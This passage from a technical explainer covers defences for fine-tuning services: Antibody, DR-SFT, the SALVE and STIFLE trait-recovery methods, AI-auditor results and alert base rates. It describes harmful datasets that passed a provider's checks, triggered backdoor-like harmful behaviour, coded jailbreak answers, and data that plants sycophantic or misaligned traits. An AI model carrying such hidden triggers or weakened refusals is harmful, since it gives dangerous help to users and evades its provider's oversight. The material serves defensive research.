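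$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{2\,p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}} + p_{\text{stripped}}}\right)$$

where the two probabilities are those that the reference models give to the token. If they agree, the model learns the token normally. If the safe model gives it a probability of 0.001 and the stripped one gives it 0.1, the update shrinks to about 2% of its normal size.

The table gives results for both methods. In the Antibody tests, 20% of the examples were openly harmful, while the DR-SFT tests put the harmful content inside ordinary examples. The two sets of tests also used different measures of harm, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

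| Method, model and task | Harmful answers, ordinary training → defence (%) | Task score, ordinary training → defence |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody, Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 36.3 → 1.5 | 92.7 → 93.6 |
| Antibody, Llama-2-7B, school maths | 23.9 → 1.2 | 10.9 → 15.1 |
| Antibody, Llama-2-7B, general instructions | 39.5 → 24.2 | 61.4 → 58.1 |
| DR-SFT, Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths | 42.2 → 1.3 | 40.6 → 38.1 |
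| DR-SFT, Llama-2-7B-Chat, summarising | 77.2 → 48.7 | 51.5 → 49.1 |
| DR-SFT, Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 81.2 → 33.3 | 76.1 → 74.4 |
| DR-SFT, Gemma-3-4B, summarising | 90.0 → 75.4 | 50.5 → 47.9 |

Across four tasks, Antibody lowered the average share of harmful answers from 33.6% to 7.0% and slightly raised average task performance. It did worst on general instructions, where an older defence called Lisa did better, allowing 11.4%. This is worrying because harmless-looking examples are easiest to hide in a general set of requests and replies. However, that test ran for 100 epochs instead of 20 and used only one random seed. Antibody's protection also weakened at ten times the default learning rate, so a provider using it should limit how far customers can raise the rate.

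DR-SFT worked very well in some cases and badly in others. It works only if the stripped model has learned the relevant kinds of harm. Otherwise the two reference models give similar outputs and nothing gets suppressed. The provider also has to run both reference models on the customer's data.

Neither method rejects anyone, so neither produces false alarms in the usual sense, but an honest customer is worse off if the model learns the task less well. With no harmful examples in the upload, Antibody raised maths accuracy from 12.2% to 15.8%. DR-SFT gives some protection against accidental damage. After An and colleagues trained three models on ordinary summaries, attacks succeeded 20% to 25% of the time. DR-SFT lowered the rate to 2.1% in Llama-2, 13.6% in Gemma and 14.2% in Qwen, but also lowered summarising performance by one to three points.

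### Reading a hidden trait out of a dataset

A provider may not know which behaviour to look for. SALVE, a method from Hu, Koyejo and Potts, tries to describe a dataset's effect in plain language. It looks for the system prompt s that would make the original model most likely to write the replies in the dataset:

$$\min_s\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

If a teacher with a system prompt wrote the replies, then given enough data, the prompt that best fits them would be the teacher's own. Searching all possible prompts is infeasible, so SALVE first optimises a prompt made of 128 embeddings, which needn't match any words. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt as text, and builds a text prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that fit the data best.

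Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested this on number sequences from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of the 20 prompts SALVE recovered, 18 named the right animal, while seven standard prompt-optimisation methods never did. SALVE's prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's real one. SALVE also worked on preference pairs chosen to make models sycophantic or misaligned. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which an AI auditor could usually identify the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the auditor's success rate was almost always near zero.

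The search scores up to 768 partial prompts on 256 examples each, or nearly 200,000 evaluations, and optimising the embeddings takes further compute. The compute needed doesn't depend on the size of the upload, so it matters most for small jobs.

These results don't yet give a detection rate for a real service. The researchers studied only datasets they had built to have hidden effects, plus random controls. An honest customer's upload usually has an obvious purpose, such as answering customers politely, and a single recovered prompt may describe only that purpose and miss a weaker second effect. SALVE's prompts can also contain made-up details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one recovered from the sycophancy data. SALVE also found traits in data that hardly changed the model trained on it, so a provider could block a harmless dataset.

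STIFLE, from Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, searches weight updates instead of text. It starts with several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A hidden trait should appear to about the same extent in every update, while useful skills should vary from task to task. STIFLE takes the average update Δ̄ and the matrix S of variation between updates, and calculates

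$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

If the trait and the skill vary independently, this divides the average in each direction by its variance. Suppose three updates have sizes of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait direction, and 2, 4 and 6 along a skill direction. The average is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average update points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and about 2.67. Dividing gives 50 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the result points mostly towards the trait.

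In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Egan and colleagues calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the update for a tenth task. This suppressed the animal preference while preserving performance on that task. Pushing the model a long way along the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, from which an investigator can identify the trait.

A fine-tuning service would find STIFLE hard to use because a customer normally uploads one dataset for one purpose. The provider could split the upload into parts, but the customer's legitimate task would be consistent across all of them, and STIFLE might pick out that task instead of a hidden trait. The method also always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure whose result a person has to interpret.

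A service could also try to predict a model's behaviour before training it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which Egan and colleagues cite, looks for hidden signals in the average of a model's internal representations over a dataset. The study by Ye and colleagues showed that people aren't good at such predictions.

### Testing the finished model

Testing the trained model can reveal a harmful update even if the training data looked harmless. If an update weakens refusals for all requests, the provider can detect this by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model answers. With 330 requests, a model that answers 2% of them gives about 7 harmful answers, and one that answers 10% gives about 33, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. An attacker who wants to remove refusals altogether therefore gains little from harmless-looking data if the provider runs a good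 test and sets a low threshold for harmful answers. The remaining danger is mostly behaviour that appears only under special conditions or that the test doesn't cover.

Egler and colleagues studied this harder problem by using OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT models on eight harmful datasets, all of which passed the service's checks, and five benign ones. Several of the harmful models behaved fairly safely on ordinary test requests and produced harmful responses only when a request followed a pattern from the training data.

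Claude Sonnet 4 then served as the auditor. It could read training examples, question both the original and fine-tuned models, and run a safety benchmark. With some sets of tools, it could also adapt the benchmark to patterns it had noticed in the data, get a summary of the whole dataset, or run Python code. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of harmful jobs detected at three false-alarm rates.

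| Tools available to the auditor (detection rate, %) | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Questions to the models only | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Data and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| The same, plus summaries | 0.0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
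| The same, plus summaries and Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Data and questions, ten audits and a lead auditor | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

The training data was the most useful single source, because the auditor used it to work out what to try on the model. The auditor learned to write in the codes that two of the attacks used, and got harmful answers in those codes. Summaries helped it find a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. It did worst on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, the data with the least visible connection to the behaviour.

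The headline result, 56.2% detection at 1% false alarms, is less precise than it looks. Each detection rate uses 100 audits of honest jobs to set the threshold, so 1% means one audit. Adding summaries cut detection at 1% false alarms from 47.7% to 4.2%, although detection at 5% rose slightly. This suggests that a few high scores for honest jobs determined the result. The 100 audits also covered only five honest datasets, 20 times each, far less variety than a real service would handle. Having a lead auditor review ten separate audits gave steadier results, but each job needed at least ten times as many audits.

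Some of the false alarms were also partly right. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were barely coherent. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers even from a benign model. Models much stronger than Sonnet 4 are now available, so an auditor built today would probably detect more attacks, but it could also raise more of these false alarms.

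### When most alerts are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alerts if malicious jobs are rare. Suppose a service handles 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and its check flags 90% of malicious jobs and 1% of legitimate ones. The check flags 9 malicious jobs and about 100 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct.

The general formula is

$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

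where π is the share of jobs that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When π is small, lowering f helps much more than raising d. The table applies the formula to the same 10,000 jobs.

| Check | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.0 | 99.9 | 8% |
| 56.2% detection, 1% false alarms | 5.6 | 99.9 | 5% |
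| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.0 | 10.0 | 47% |
| Two independent checks, each 90% and 1% | 8.1 | 1.0 | 89% |

The last row assumes that a job counts as suspicious only if both checks flag it. Its result supports running a cheap check on every job and an expensive audit on the hundred or so that it flags. But the row treats the two checks as independent, and real checks aren't. An honest dataset that weakens refusals would fail a behavioural test, and an auditor would probably also give the model a high score, so the true result would fall between the first row and the last. The audit also can't catch a backdoored model that passes the first check, because the auditor never sees it.

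The harm from a false alert depends on how the service responds. If it rejects every flagged job, it turns away about 11 honest customers for each attacker it stops. If it filters the data and trains again, an honest customer loses a few examples and some time, so the service can use a more sensitive check.

### Size limits and honest customers

A filter can help even if it misses some damaging examples. In the toy count for ordinary examples, the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of c, the useful movement per example, so an attacker needs four times as much data if a filter halves c.

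Limiting the size of uploads could make a harmful update harder to reproduce, but the limit would have to be low. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 examples with c = 0.05 still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the target, and keeping it below 0.5 would require a limit of about 133 examples. OpenAI's guide suggests starting with 50 examples and adding more if they help, so a limit that low would stop many honest customers from getting the model they need. It might not stop an attacker either, because 100 selected examples were enough to weaken refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so a limit would have to count all the data used since the original model, and the safety tests would also have to compare the result with that original model.

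The rule is more encouraging for checks on whole datasets. If the provider knows which direction to measure, the strength of the evidence grows with c√n, where n is the number of examples. An attacker who halves c and uses four times as much data leaves c√n unchanged, so the dataset as a whole is no harder to detect, even though each example is. This holds only under the assumptions of the toy count.

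Honest customers whose data weakens refusals by accident may greatly outnumber attackers. If this happened in only 2% of the 9,990 honest jobs, there would be about 200 such models, compared with 10 malicious ones. Blocking one of these 200 models would be correct even though the customer meant no harm, since anyone who used it could get harmful answers. A provider therefore doesn't need to know the customer's intent to decide whether to release a model. Intent matters when the provider decides whether to close the account, but a failed safety test is poor evidence of intent.

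If the damage is accidental, repairing the model is better than rejecting the job. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals in GPT-4.1 after it had been trained on openly harmful data, so a provider could add a few to a failed job and train again at very little expense. The provider would then have to check that the model still does the customer's task and still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.
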